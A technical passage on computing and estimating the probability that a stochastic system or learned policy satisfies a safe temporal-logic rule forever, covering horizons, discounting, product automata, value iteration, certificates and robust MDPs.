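When a system runs forever with some risk at each step, the satisfaction probability can be 0 however small that risk is. Suppose every step breaks the rule with probability ε, independently of the others. The probability of no violation in n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0 for every ε > 0 and stays at 1 for ε = 0, so the satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1. At one step per second, a system with ε = 10⁻⁹ would run for more than thirty years on average before its first violation, but its satisfaction probability is 0, the same as that of a system that fails within the first minute. Unbounded noise would create a risk of this kind, which is why Reed and Lahijanian rule it out.

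In the running example, the finished state prevents this. Let δ be the probability that the machine finishes from s₀ at a given step, with any change in δ offset by an opposite change in the probability of staying in s₀. Let r be the probability that a warning repeats under "cool". Each time the machine is in s₀, it finishes at the next step with probability δ, goes on to two successive warnings with probability 0.2r, and otherwise returns to s₀. The satisfaction probability is therefore δ/(δ + 0.2r), provided the denominator is nonzero.

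| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 0.833 | 0.333 | 0.048 | 0 |
| r = 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.833 | 0.333 | 0 |
| r = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we remove s₂ and add its 0.1 to the probability of staying in s₀, we move from the first column to the last, and the probability of satisfying the formula falls from 5/6 to 0. As long as the machine can finish, this probability approaches 1 smoothly as r decreases to 0, but in the last column, where it cannot finish, the probability is 0 for every positive r and jumps to 1 at r = 0. Without s₂, the machines with r = 0.1 and r = 0.01 therefore both score 0, even though the first pair of warnings takes 60 transitions on average to complete in the first machine and 600 in the second.

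Kupferman and Gal Vardi call a prefix a probabilistic bad prefix if the probability of satisfying the formula after it is 0, even though some continuations do satisfy it. For the machine without s₂ and with r > 0, every prefix is of this kind, including the single label ∅ at the start. The probability of violation is therefore 1 even before an ordinary bad prefix appears.

A policy that risks breaking the rule at every step can still have a positive probability of never breaking it, if the risk shrinks fast enough. If the risks at successive steps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability of never breaking the rule is ½. With risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of surviving the first n steps is 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0. When each risk is below 1, the probability of never breaking the rule is positive exactly when the sum of the risks is finite. A learning agent that tries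 a dangerous action less and less often can therefore keep a positive satisfaction probability, provided that it cuts back fast enough.

The jump also makes the satisfaction probability hard to learn from data. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, consider an agent that must stay in a good state forever and has two actions, each of which keeps it there with some unknown probability. If that probability is 1 for one action and just below 1 for the other, always taking the first succeeds with probability 1 and always taking the second succeeds with probability 0. No fixed number of trials is enough to tell the two actions apart, since the second action's probability of keeping the agent in the good state may be arbitrarily close to 1. With discounted rewards, by contrast, a sufficiently accurate model always yields a nearly optimal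 policy.

Extra information about the system removes this obstacle. For example, an agent may know that a failure probability is either 0 or at least 0.01. If it is at least 0.01, the probability of 459 trials in a row without a failure is below 1 per cent. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) mentions learning methods that rely on this kind of knowledge, such as the smallest non-zero transition probability. It also reports that for LTL in general, no learning algorithm can guarantee near-optimality with high confidence independently of the transition probabilities.

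### Bounded horizons

The simplest reply is to require the rule only for the first T steps. With a constant risk ε per step, the satisfaction probability becomes (1 − ε)ᵀ:

| | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| ε = 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.368 |
| ε = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Over a finite horizon of T steps, the satisfaction probability (1 − ε)^T no longer jumps as ε varies. An error of η in the estimate of ε changes the result by at most Tη, so for T = 1,000 an agent has to know ε to within 0.00001 to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 in the satisfaction probability. The formula also gives the maximum risk per step for a required satisfaction probability. To keep the rule for 1,000 steps with probability 0.95, the risk per step may be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/1000), or about one in 19,500.

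A bounded horizon suits a task with a known length, such as a flight or a battery charge. Otherwise the choice of T is arbitrary, and violations after step T do not count. Renewing the guarantee each period does not extend it to the whole run. If each period independently succeeds with probability 0.95, the probability that fourteen periods all succeed is below one half.

A lower bound on the satisfaction probability may fall to zero as the horizon T grows because slack accumulates in the method, even if the system itself is safe. *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (2018) computes satisfaction probabilities on a simplified model and then bounds the probability for the real system. One of its lower bounds tends to zero for long horizons, which makes it useless for infinite ones, and the paper replaces it with bounds from a robust form of dynamic programming.

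### Discounting

The other common reply is to give later steps less weight. Many methods for safe reinforcement learning limit the expected discounted cost, in which each visit to an unsafe state adds to the total. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli distinguish this from limiting the probability of ever reaching such a state. Littman and colleagues show with a small example that the two can conflict. One action leads through a bad state for a single step and then to the goal. The other leads to the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise gets stuck in a bad state forever. Only the second can reach the goal without entering a bad state, so it is always better for that task. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty above 0.16 makes the agent prefer the second action when p = 0.1. When p = 0.3, no penalty does, because the expected discounted cost of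 getting stuck is always greater than the cost of one certain visit.

Littman and colleagues therefore discount the logic instead of the cost. In their geometric LTL, an operator expires at each step with a fixed probability 1 − μ, and "always g" requires g only until it expires. Suppose that a system in a good state leaves it with probability ε per step. At each good state the requirement expires successfully with probability 1 − μ, and otherwise the system has to reach another good state. The value V therefore satisfies V = (1 − μ) + μ(1 − ε)V, so that

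V = (1 − μ)/(1 − μ + με).

The paper prints a slightly different expression, which uses the probability of staying in the good state where it should use the probability of leaving it. For μ = 0.9, the value is 1 at ε = 0, 0.991 at ε = 0.001 and 0.917 at ε = 0.01. The value changes smoothly, by at most μ/(1 − μ) times the error in ε, or 9 times here, so an agent can estimate it from finitely many trials. Expiry has the same effect as giving every step a chance of 1 − μ to end the task safely. The machine's finished state, which it can enter from s₀ at any step, does something similar within the model.

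The price is that the discount factor can decide which policy counts as safer. Compare a policy that takes a single risk of 5 per cent at the first step and is safe ever after with one that takes a risk of 0.1 per cent at every step:

| Policy | Forever | First 10 steps | First 1,000 steps | μ = 0.9 | μ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one risk of 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.951 |
| 0.1% at every step | 0 | 0.990 | 0.368 | 0.991 | 0.910 |

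The order changes at a horizon of about 51 steps, or at μ ≈ 0.981. To choose a discount factor that agrees with the infinite-horizon ranking, the designer would have to know the small risk in advance, which is usually what they are trying to find out. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* raises the same objection to methods that turn an LTL formula into discounted rewards while preserving the best policies, because these methods need parameters that depend on the unknown transition probabilities. When the paper appeared, it was still an open question whether an algorithm can always solve the problem of finding a policy for a known MDP under the discounted logic that the paper studies.

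## Computing the probability when the model is known

The previous formulas express the satisfaction probability as an infinite sum over shortest violations and as a limit over longer and longer runs. If the model is finite and known, and the policy has finite memory, we can compute the exact value with a finite calculation. We track the system and the bad-prefix automaton together, compute the probability that they ever reach a violated state, and subtract it from one.

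### The product chain

We write δ(q, b) for the state that the automaton enters when it reads the label b in state q. The calculation has five steps:

1. Build the bad-prefix automaton of φ.
2. Form the product chain. Its states are pairs (s, q) of a system state and an automaton state, together with the policy's memory state if it has one. The chain starts with the system's start state and the automaton state reached by reading that state's label. If the system moves from s to s′, the pair moves from (s, q) to (s′, δ(q, L(s′))) with the same probability.
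3. Search backwards from the violated states, those in which the automaton accepts. Any state that the search does not reach can never lead to a violation. Give these impossible states the value 0 and the violated states the value 1.
4. For every other state, write an equation saying that its value is the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. Solve these equations.
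5. Subtract the value of the start state from 1.

For the machine and the rule "never two warnings in a row", there are nine pairs, but the chain can reach only six of them. Three contain the violated automaton state q₂, and we can merge these into one. Under "always cool", the product chain is:

| From | (s₀, q₀) | (s₁, q₁) | (s₂, q₀) | violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s₀, q₀) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
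| (s₁, q₁) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| (s₂, q₀) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The construction needs a deterministic automaton, because there is no straightforward way to define the product's transition probabilities if the automaton has several possible next states (Baier, Größer and Ciesinski, 2009, *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems*).

### Reaching a violated state and violating φ are the same event

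Each path x₀ a₀ x₁ a₁ … of the system corresponds to exactly one path of the product, because the labels determine the automaton states. Prefixes of the two paths with the same length have the same probability, since the automaton's moves add no randomness. At step n, the automaton has read the labels L(x₀) … L(xₙ).

Suppose the path violates φ. Since φ is safe, the trace has a bad prefix L(x₀) … L(xₙ) for some n. The automaton accepts every bad prefix, so the product is in a violated state at step n.

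If the product is in a violated state at step n, then L(x₀) … L(xₙ) is a bad prefix, because the automaton accepts only bad prefixes. No continuation of a bad prefix satisfies φ, so the path violates φ.

The probability of violating φ is therefore the probability of reaching a violated state. For LTL formulas that are not safe, reaching a state once is not enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula, so the algorithm must first find the parts of the product where a run can stay forever while satisfying it.

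### Solving the example

Let x be the probability of a violation from s₀, and y the probability from s₁ just after a first warning. Under "always cool", the equations are

x = 0.7x + 0.2y and y = 0.9x + 0.1.

The first equation gives x = 2y/3. Substituting this into the second gives y = 0.6y + 0.1, so y = 1/4 and x = 1/6. The satisfaction probability is 5/6.

Under "always push", a warning leads to a second warning with probability 0.4 and otherwise to the finished state. The second equation becomes y = 0.4, so x = 4/15 and the satisfaction probability is 1 − x = 11/15.

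A policy with memory needs more product states. One example is "cool at the first warning and push at every later one". After the first warning has passed, this policy acts like "always push", so its violation probability from s₀ is then 4/15. The violation probability is 0.9 × 4/15 + 0.1 = 0.34 at the first warning and ⅔ × 0.34 = 17/75 at the start.

| Policy | Violation after a first warning | Violation from the start | Satisfaction |
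|---|---|---|---|
| always cool | 1/4 | 1/6 | 5/6 ≈ 0.833 |
| cool first, push later | 17/50 | 17/75 | 58/75 ≈ 0.773 |
| fair coin at each warning | 5/14 | 5/21 | 16/21 ≈ 0.762 |
| always push | 2/5 | 4/15 | 11/15 ≈ 0.733 |

### Why the impossible states come first

The calculation above used the value 0 for the finished state s₂. The equation for s₂ alone would not give this value. The machine stays in s₂ forever, so the equation is v = v, and every number solves it. If we leave v open, the equations for "always cool" give

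x = 1/6 + (5/6)v.

The equations hold for v = 0, which gives the right answer, but also for v = ½, which gives x = 7/12, and for v = 1, which gives every state a violation probability of 1. The correct solution is the least one with values between 0 and 1. An equation that only requires a state's value to equal the average of its successors' values cannot rule out a loop in which every state has a high value because the others do.

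Once step 3 has fixed the impossible states at 0, only one solution remains. Let D be the largest difference between two solutions at any state. If a state where the difference is D is violated or impossible, both solutions have the same value there, so D = 0. Otherwise, D is the average of the differences at the state's successors. None of these exceeds D, so they all equal D, and the same applies to their successors. The state can reach a violated state, where both solutions have the value 1, so D = 0 in this case too.

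If we solve for the probability of satisfaction instead, the correct solution is the greatest one, in which s₂ has the value 1.

### Does the automaton read the first label?

The product in step 2 follows Baier and colleagues' textbook definition. It starts in (s, δ(q₀, L(s))), so the automaton has already read the label of the start state s. Definition 4 of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead starts the automaton in q₀. At each move the automaton reads the label of the state the system enters, so it skips the label of the start state.

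This makes no difference when the machine starts in s₀, because reading the empty label leaves the automaton in q₀. Suppose, however, that the machine starts in s₁, with a warning already showing. The two products then give different violation probabilities:

| First action in s₁, cooling later | Textbook product | Definition 4 |
|---|---|---|
| cool | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| push | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Under Definition 4, the initial warning does not count, so a second warning at the next step looks like the first. Pushing then seems safer than cooling, although it is more dangerous. If the designer allows a violation probability of 0.2, a shield based on these numbers would let the agent push, even though the actual risk is 0.4. No policy starting from s₁ can meet the limit of 0.2.

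Starting the automaton in δ(q_init, L(s_init)) fixes the problem, as does adding a new start state that leads to the real one with probability 1. The paper describes its definition as an extension of the usual product, so the difference is probably a mistake.

Under another convention, the automaton reads the label of the state the system leaves, so it still reads every label, but one step late. This doesn't change the probability over an infinite run, but a calculation limited to ten steps misses violations at the tenth step.

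### The best policy and its memory

To find the best policy, we replace the average over the policy's actions by a minimum over the available actions. These are the Bellman equations, and for the machine the only one that changes is

y = min(0.9x + 0.1, 0.4).

Policy iteration solves such equations by improving a policy repeatedly. We start with "always push", which gives x = 4/15 and y = 0.4. Cooling once would lower y to 0.34, so we switch to "cool" and solve again. Now y = 1/4, and pushing would raise it to 0.4, so "always cool" is optimal. Taking the maximum instead shows that "always push" is the worst policy. Every policy for the machine, including those with memory and randomness, therefore satisfies the rule with a probability between 11/15 and 5/6.

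For the best policy, we have to give the value 0 to every state from which some policy avoids violation with certainty, even if a violation is possible from there. The solution is then unique. Suppose, for example, that in some state the agent can either wait, which changes nothing, or take a risk that breaks the rule with probability ½ and otherwise ends safely. The equation for this state is v = min(v, ½), which every v from 0 to ½ satisfies, but the right value is 0 because the agent can wait forever.

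For the worst policy, the equation is v = max(v, ½), which every number from ½ to 1 solves. This contradicts a theorem in Baier and colleagues' chapter that the solution for maximal probabilities is unique once the states that cannot reach the target have the value 0. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) attributes the extra solutions to end components, sets of states that a policy can stay in forever. The least solution is still correct, and the chapter's linear programme finds it by minimising the sum of the values.

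For reaching a set of states, Baier and colleagues report that a deterministic, memoryless policy is always among the best. This applies to the product, but not to the original system. Consider a robot in a corridor between two rooms, a and b. A coin toss first sends it to one of the rooms and then back to the corridor. After that, the robot repeatedly chooses a room, visits it and returns. The rule is

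φ = G¬a ∨ G¬b,

which means that the robot must avoid at least one of the rooms forever. It should keep returning to the room that the coin chose, but the corridor looks the same in both cases.

| Policy in the corridor | Probability of satisfying φ |
|---|---|
| always a | 1/2 |
| always b | 1/2 |
| choose a with a fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| return to the room of the first visit | 1 |

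Randomising without memory is worst, because the robot eventually visits both rooms. Remembering one bit is enough to satisfy the formula with probability 1. The product already contains this bit, since the automaton has separate states for "only a so far" and "only b so far". The best policy on the product depends only on the current pair of model state and automaton state, so the robot can follow it by running the automaton as its memory.

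A shield needs the same information. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keeps in memory the automaton state and a violation budget, which is the probability of violation the agent is still allowed.

### Exact solution and value iteration

For a fixed policy, Gaussian elimination solves the equations exactly if the transition probabilities are fractions. With exact arithmetic, however, the numerators and denominators can become very long. Most tools therefore use value iteration, which starts with 1 at the violated states and 0 everywhere else, and then recalculates every value from its successors' values. For "always cool", the first rounds are:

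| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.034 | 0.0474 |
| y | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.1306 |

After n rounds, x is the probability of a violation within n transitions, so value iteration evaluates the limit formula for safe formulas. It approaches the least solution because it starts from below, even if we have not fixed the values of states from which a violation is impossible at 0. Baier and colleagues describe a faster version that recalculates a state's value only after the value of one of its successors has changed.

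The algorithm usually stops when no value changes by more than a small threshold, such as 10⁻⁶, but this does not bound the error. Suppose a system violates the property with probability ε at each step, finishes safely with probability ε, and otherwise stays where it is. The violation probability is ½, since both outcomes are equally likely. For ε = 10⁻⁷, the first round changes the value from 0 to 10⁻⁷. This change is below the threshold, so the algorithm stops and reports a violation probability of 10⁻⁷.

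In this example the remaining error is always 1/(2ε) times the next change. With ε = 10⁻⁴, a change of 10⁻⁶ leaves an error of 0.005. In slow systems the changes stay small for a long time, but they add up. As with the limit formula, the error makes the policy look safer than it is.

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reports that PRISM and Storm, two widely used programs for this kind of analysis, used value iteration by default at the time, and that the problem also occurs on practical benchmarks.

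Stopping after a fixed number of steps can be deliberate. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty et al., 2026) defines the risk of a state as the lowest probability of violation within h steps that any policy can achieve. Its shield blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. For the machine, the risk at the start is 0.103 for h = 10 and 0.167 for the whole run. With a threshold of 0.15, the start state therefore counts as safe over ten steps but dangerous over an infinite run.

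### Bounds from both sides

Three variants of value iteration also calculate an upper bound on the violation probability, so they can stop when the two bounds are close.

Interval iteration runs a second calculation that starts with 1 instead of 0 at every undecided state, meaning every state that is neither violated nor impossible. The upper values fall towards the solution while the lower values rise. Both reach the same limit only if the equations have a single solution. As *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) notes, interval iteration therefore needs the MDP in a suitable form. Tools achieve this by merging the states of each end component before they start.

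Sound value iteration can give tighter bounds from the same number of rounds. Let xₖ(s) be the probability of a violation within k steps from s, and rₖ(s) the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps. Let u be the largest violation probability of any undecided state. At a state s with this probability, u ≤ xₖ(s) + rₖ(s)u, so u is at most xₖ(s)/(1 − rₖ(s)). The largest of these ratios over all undecided states is therefore an upper bound on u, provided that every rₖ(s) is below 1. Similarly, the smallest ratio is a lower bound on every undecided state's violation probability. We then use these two bounds, instead of 0 and 1, to bound the violation probability of runs that are still undecided after k steps.

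For the machine under "always cool", a run is still undecided after k steps with probability 0.9ᵏ. The methods give these bounds on the satisfaction probability, which is 0.8333:

| Rounds | Interval iteration | Sound value iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5481 to 0.8967 | 0.7968 to 0.8414 |
| 20 | 0.7339 to 0.8554 | 0.8239 to 0.8354 |
| 50 | 0.8291 to 0.8343 | 0.8330 to 0.8334 |

In the slow system with ε = 10⁻⁷, interval iteration needs about 69 million rounds to bring the bounds within 10⁻⁶ of each other. Sound value iteration needs one round, because the ratio is already ε/(2ε) = ½ after the first. This comparison favors sound value iteration, since the system has only one undecided state.

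Optimistic value iteration first runs ordinary value iteration until the changes are small. It then guesses slightly higher values and recalculates them once. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound, because further rounds could never raise the values, and they would converge to a solution, which cannot be below the least solution. If the check fails, the algorithm continues iterating and tries another guess. In the slow system, the check rejects every guess below ½, so stopping too early only increases the running time. *Optimistic Value Iteration* notes that difficult cases may need many attempts, and that the method can then be slower than the other two.

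### Certificates

The check in optimistic value iteration is useful even if someone else has done the calculation. For "always cool", suppose a program claims that the violation probability is at most 0.17 from s₀ and at most 0.255 after a first warning. We insert these numbers into the right-hand sides of the equations:

0.7 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.255 = 0.17 and 0.9 × 0.17 + 0.1 = 0.253.

Neither result exceeds the claimed value, so both claims are correct, regardless of how the program found the numbers. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shield from values that pass this kind of check, so they do not need the exact solution.

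For lower bounds, the results must not be below the claimed values. The claimed values 0.16 and 0.24 pass because they give 0.16 and 0.244. This check alone is too weak, since claiming 1 everywhere would also pass. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a distance for each state, which shows that the chain can reach a violation from every state whose lower bound is positive. The distance is 1 after a first warning and 2 from s₀. The finished state has no finite distance, so its lower bound must be 0. Together, the two certificates prove that the satisfaction probability is between 0.83 and 0.84.

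The paper adds certificates to Storm and presents an independent checker, proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to the nearest representable number, which can push a value slightly in the wrong direction and make the certificate fail. Rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down helped, as did mixing each new value with a small share of the old one.

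In the experiments, each computation was limited to 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory, and the bounds had to agree to a relative precision of 10⁻⁶. Between them, exact policy iteration and the best version of interval iteration solved and certified 396 of 447 instances, and each solved many that the other could not. (The paper describes two benchmark sets of 366 and 71 instances, which total 437 rather than 447.)

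Producing a certificate usually took at most twice as long as plain exact policy iteration, and about 1.5 to 4 times as long as plain interval iteration. Producing one usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, and usually ran out of time for models with more than ten million states. The verified checker needed a few seconds for 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for a million.

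These certificates cover reachability and expected rewards, so a designer can use them for a safe formula after forming the product. They do not verify the product, so the checker would accept a correct solution for one that skipped the first label. The proof also does not cover the step that turns a high-level description into an MDP.

Another type, called Farkas certificates, comes from linear programming. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that these certify only that the probability from the initial state meets a given threshold. The certificates above bound the probability from every state.

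### What PRISM and Storm offer

Both programs take a description of a model and a property in temporal logic. They can calculate the highest or lowest probability over all policies, or check either against a threshold. To evaluate one policy, the user supplies the Markov chain it induces.

For a full LTL formula, *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes the standard procedure: build a deterministic automaton, form its product with the model, analyse the product's graph and calculate reachability probabilities. PRISM can store the model state by state or as decision diagrams, which save memory by sharing repeated parts of the transition matrix.

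*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) presents Storm's current features using a children's board game in which players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. Users can write the model in Python instead of a special modelling language and extract the best policy as well as its probability. Storm also handles rewards, several objectives at once, transition probabilities known only to lie in intervals, and agents that cannot see the full state.

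The full game has about 22,500 states, and a small version with two kinds of fruit has 90. The software finds the states by starting from the initial one and following every action. It merges two states if the user's code treats them as equal, so that code has to compare everything that matters for the future. In the running example, if a user formed the product by hand and forgot to compare the automaton states, the software would merge a violated state with an unviolated one.

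### The cost for long formulas

The number of states in the product is at most the number of system states times the number of automaton states, times the number of memory states if the policy has any. Solving the equations takes time polynomial in this size, so for long formulas the automaton contributes most to the running time. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* gives the complexity for PRISM's logic as doubly exponential in the size of the formula and polynomial in the size of the MDP. If the formulas contain no nested temporal operators, the complexity is only linear in the size of the formula.

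The choice of tool for building the automaton also affects scalability. To maximise the probability that some finite prefix satisfies an LTLf formula, Wells and colleagues compared translating the problem into ordinary LTL with using tools made for finite traces. The finite-trace tools scaled better. A trace violates a safe formula when one of its finite prefixes is bad, so these tools could also build bad-prefix automata.

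Any algorithm that finds the best policy for an arbitrary LTL formula needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. Computing the probability for a fixed policy is easier because the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. Müller's *Alternative Automata-based Approaches to Probabilistic Model Checking* describes several methods for Markov chains that need only exponential time in the size of the formula.

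Courcoubetis and Yannakakis found one that uses no automaton. It removes the temporal operators from the formula one at a time, starting from the inside, and changes the chain to match. For G(w → X¬w) under "always cool", it works as follows:

1. The innermost temporal formula is X¬w, "no warning at the next step". Calculate its probability in each state: 0.8 in s₀, 0.9 in s₁ and 1 in s₂.
2. Split each state into a copy where X¬w will turn out true and a copy where it will turn out false. The state s₂ needs only one copy. The machine starts in the "true" copy of s₀ with probability 0.8 and in the "false" copy with probability 0.2.
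3. Adjust the transitions. From the "false" copy of s₀, the next state is always s₁. From the "true" copy, it is s₀ with probability 0.7/0.8 and s₂ with probability 0.1/0.8. The chain then picks a copy of the next state with the probabilities from step 1.
4. Replace X¬w by a new proposition n that is true in the "true" copies. The formula becomes G(w → n), which only the "false" copy of s₁ violates.

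The probability of ever reaching that copy is 7/48 from the "true" copy of s₀ and 1/4 from the "false" one. The total is 0.8 × 7/48 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 1/6, as before. Each step at most doubles the number of states, so for a formula with k temporal operators the number grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ.

Another method uses unambiguous automata, which may have several possible next states but have exactly one accepting run for every trace they accept. Adding the probabilities of the different choices therefore doesn't count any trace twice. An automaton for "heads at some point" that can accept at any head is ambiguous. A sequence with three heads has three accepting runs, so adding the probabilities over runs gives the expected number of heads instead of a probability.

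Earlier work claimed a polynomial-time method for computing the probability that an unambiguous automaton accepts a trace generated by a Markov chain. Müller showed that this method was flawed. It searched for single states from which acceptance has probability 1, and such states may not exist. Müller's replacement, which does run in polynomial time, searches for sets of automaton states that together have acceptance probability 1.

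Neither approach can be used directly to find a best policy, because both use information about the future. In the split chain, a policy that could see which copy of s₀ it was in would know whether a warning comes next, which no real agent knows. Müller also studied good-for-games automata, which are suitable for MDPs because they can make each choice from the labels read so far. In his experiments, those built by an existing construction performed worse than deterministic automata.

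## The probability when the model or the observations are uncertain

The calculation on the product chain requires exact transition probabilities, which designers rarely know. They usually have data from recorded runs or a simulator instead, and this data may leave the satisfaction probability uncertain. The agent may also act on faulty sensor readings.

### Estimating the probability from sampled runs

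Suppose we want to know how likely a policy is to keep a rule for the first n steps. We can sample m independent runs of n steps and take the share without a violation. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to be from its expected value. The estimate is within e of the true probability with confidence 1 − α if

m ≥ ln(2/α) / (2e²).

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this bound in a shield that estimates, before each action, the probability that the agent's policy stays safe for the next n steps. If the estimate is too low, the shield hands control to a backup policy. For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the bound gives 18,445 runs. This number doesn't depend on the size of the system or on n, but halving the error quadruples it.

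The agent cannot sample the real future, so it samples runs from a learned model, which adds a second source of error. If the model's distribution over next states is off by at most t in total variation at every step, the n-step probability can be off by up to nt. To keep the model error to at most e/2, t must be at most e/(2n). This leaves e/2 for sampling error, which raises the number of runs needed to 73,778.

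*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) gives a condition for continuous states that implies this limit. The 2023 paper allows t to be e/n, which is correct only if the paper measures distance by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance.

For n = 1,000 and e = 0.01, the model may be wrong by only five in a million per step, and this tolerance shrinks to zero as n grows. By the 2023 paper's bounds, learning a model of a system with three states and two actions from counts takes about 49 million samples of each action in a given state to predict ten steps with an error of 0.01. Sampling the real system directly takes 18,445 runs of ten steps, or about 184,000 transitions, but those runs evaluate only one policy, while a learned model can be used for many.

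Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption that the model is accurate in every state quite strong. Their experiments suggest that the shield can help even without a proof that this assumption holds. In the easiest of three simulated driving tasks, shielded agents committed between 9,354 and 13,937 violations during training, depending on the variant, while an agent trained with a standard penalty method committed 24,996.

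### Why no sample size is enough for an infinite run

All these bounds apply to a fixed number of steps. A finite run can show that a policy has broken a safe formula, but not that it will satisfy the formula forever.

A system that never breaks the rule satisfies it with probability 1, while a system that breaks it with probability ε > 0 at every step satisfies it with probability 0, however small ε is. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰ and an engineer records 18,445 runs of 1,000 steps each, about 18 million steps, the risky system produces no violation with probability above 99.8%. The data are then exactly what the safe system would have produced, so any method that correctly reports 1 for the safe system also reports 1 for the risky one, which is wrong. Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem, because the same argument applies with a smaller ε.

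Some outside knowledge can remove the difficulty, such as the fact that a finished machine gives no more warnings. Under "always cool", only about 3 runs in 100,000 are still undecided after 100 transitions. An engineer who knows that the finished state is safe can therefore estimate the infinite-horizon probability to within about 0.01 from 18,445 runs of 100 transitions. The engineer can count the undecided runs in the data, but must know from another source that the finished state stays safe forever.

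### Learning a policy from finite data

The same obstacle affects an agent that has to find a good policy. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when a learning algorithm can be "probably approximately correct". Such an algorithm must work for any error tolerance and any confidence level below 100%. With that confidence, it must find a policy whose satisfaction probability is within the tolerance of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on the tolerance, the confidence level and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

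This is provably possible exactly for the formulas whose truth is decided by a fixed number of steps. F≤10 p is one of these formulas, but G¬p and "never two warnings in a row" are not.

The example uses two MDPs. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. One action moves the agent to a good state h with probability p and otherwise leaves it in g. The other moves it to a bad state q with probability p and otherwise leaves it in g. The MDPs differ only in which action can lead to h and which can lead to q. A policy that always takes the action that can lead to h satisfies the formula G¬q with probability 1, and a policy that always takes the other action satisfies it with probability 0.

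Until the agent has seen a transition out of g, it can only guess which action is right. With N samples, it sees one with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This bound is 0.1% for N = 10,000 and p = 10⁻⁷, and for any fixed N it approaches 0 as p does. A bounded formula such as G≤100 ¬q avoids the problem, because when p is that small, an agent that takes the wrong action is still unlikely to reach q within 100 steps.

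Yang and colleagues sort the ways out into four groups:

- Designers can restrict themselves to bounded formulas.
- They can accept a best-effort confidence interval, which in the worst case runs from 0 to 1.
- They can change the objective, for instance by discounting.
- They can make assumptions about the environment.

A known minimum transition probability is an assumption of the last kind, because it limits how many samples the agent needs in order to observe a transition out of g. It also helps to know the MDP's graph, meaning which transitions are possible, because the agent then knows which states can never lead to a violation.

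### The worst-case satisfaction probability

We can keep every model compatible with the data instead of a single estimate. A robust MDP gives each state and action a set of probability distributions over next states. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe it as a game against an adversary, which picks a distribution from the set after each finite path. Once we fix the adversary, the robust MDP becomes an ordinary MDP in which the policy has a satisfaction probability. The worst-case satisfaction probability is the greatest lower bound of these values over all adversaries. A policy satisfies P≥λ(φ) in the robust MDP if it does so against every adversary.

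Let r again be the probability that "cool" leads to a second warning. The satisfaction probability of "always cool" is 1/(1 + 2r), which is 5/6 for r = 0.1. If we know only that r lies between 0.05 and 0.15, the satisfaction probability lies between 10/13 and 10/11, or about 0.769 and 0.909. The policy therefore meets P≥0.75 for every r in this range but may fail P≥0.8.

The real machine has one fixed r, whereas the adversary may choose a new value at every warning. This makes no difference here, because the highest r is always the worst. In other systems, this freedom can make the worst-case probability lower than the probability under any fixed model, so it is still a valid lower bound but a pessimistic one.

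Uncertainty can also change which action is best. After a first warning, "cool" leads to a violation with probability 3r/(1 + 2r) if the agent always cools, and "push" leads to one with probability 0.4. These probabilities are equal at r = 2/11, or about 0.182. If the data are consistent with a higher r, "push" has the lower worst-case probability of violation, even if the true r is 0.1.

### Learning the intervals from data

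To build a robust MDP from data, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample every action in every state many times and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each transition. The interval excludes probabilities so low that seeing the transition at least as often as in the data would be too unlikely, and probabilities so high that seeing it at most that often would be too unlikely. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution, so it also works for small samples.

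The table applies the method to "cool", with all other probabilities known. In each row, the machine repeated the warning in a tenth of the trials.

| Trials of "cool" | Repeated warnings | 95% interval for r | Satisfaction probability of "always cool" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.003 to 0.445 | 0.529 to 0.995 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.049 to 0.176 | 0.739 to 0.911 |
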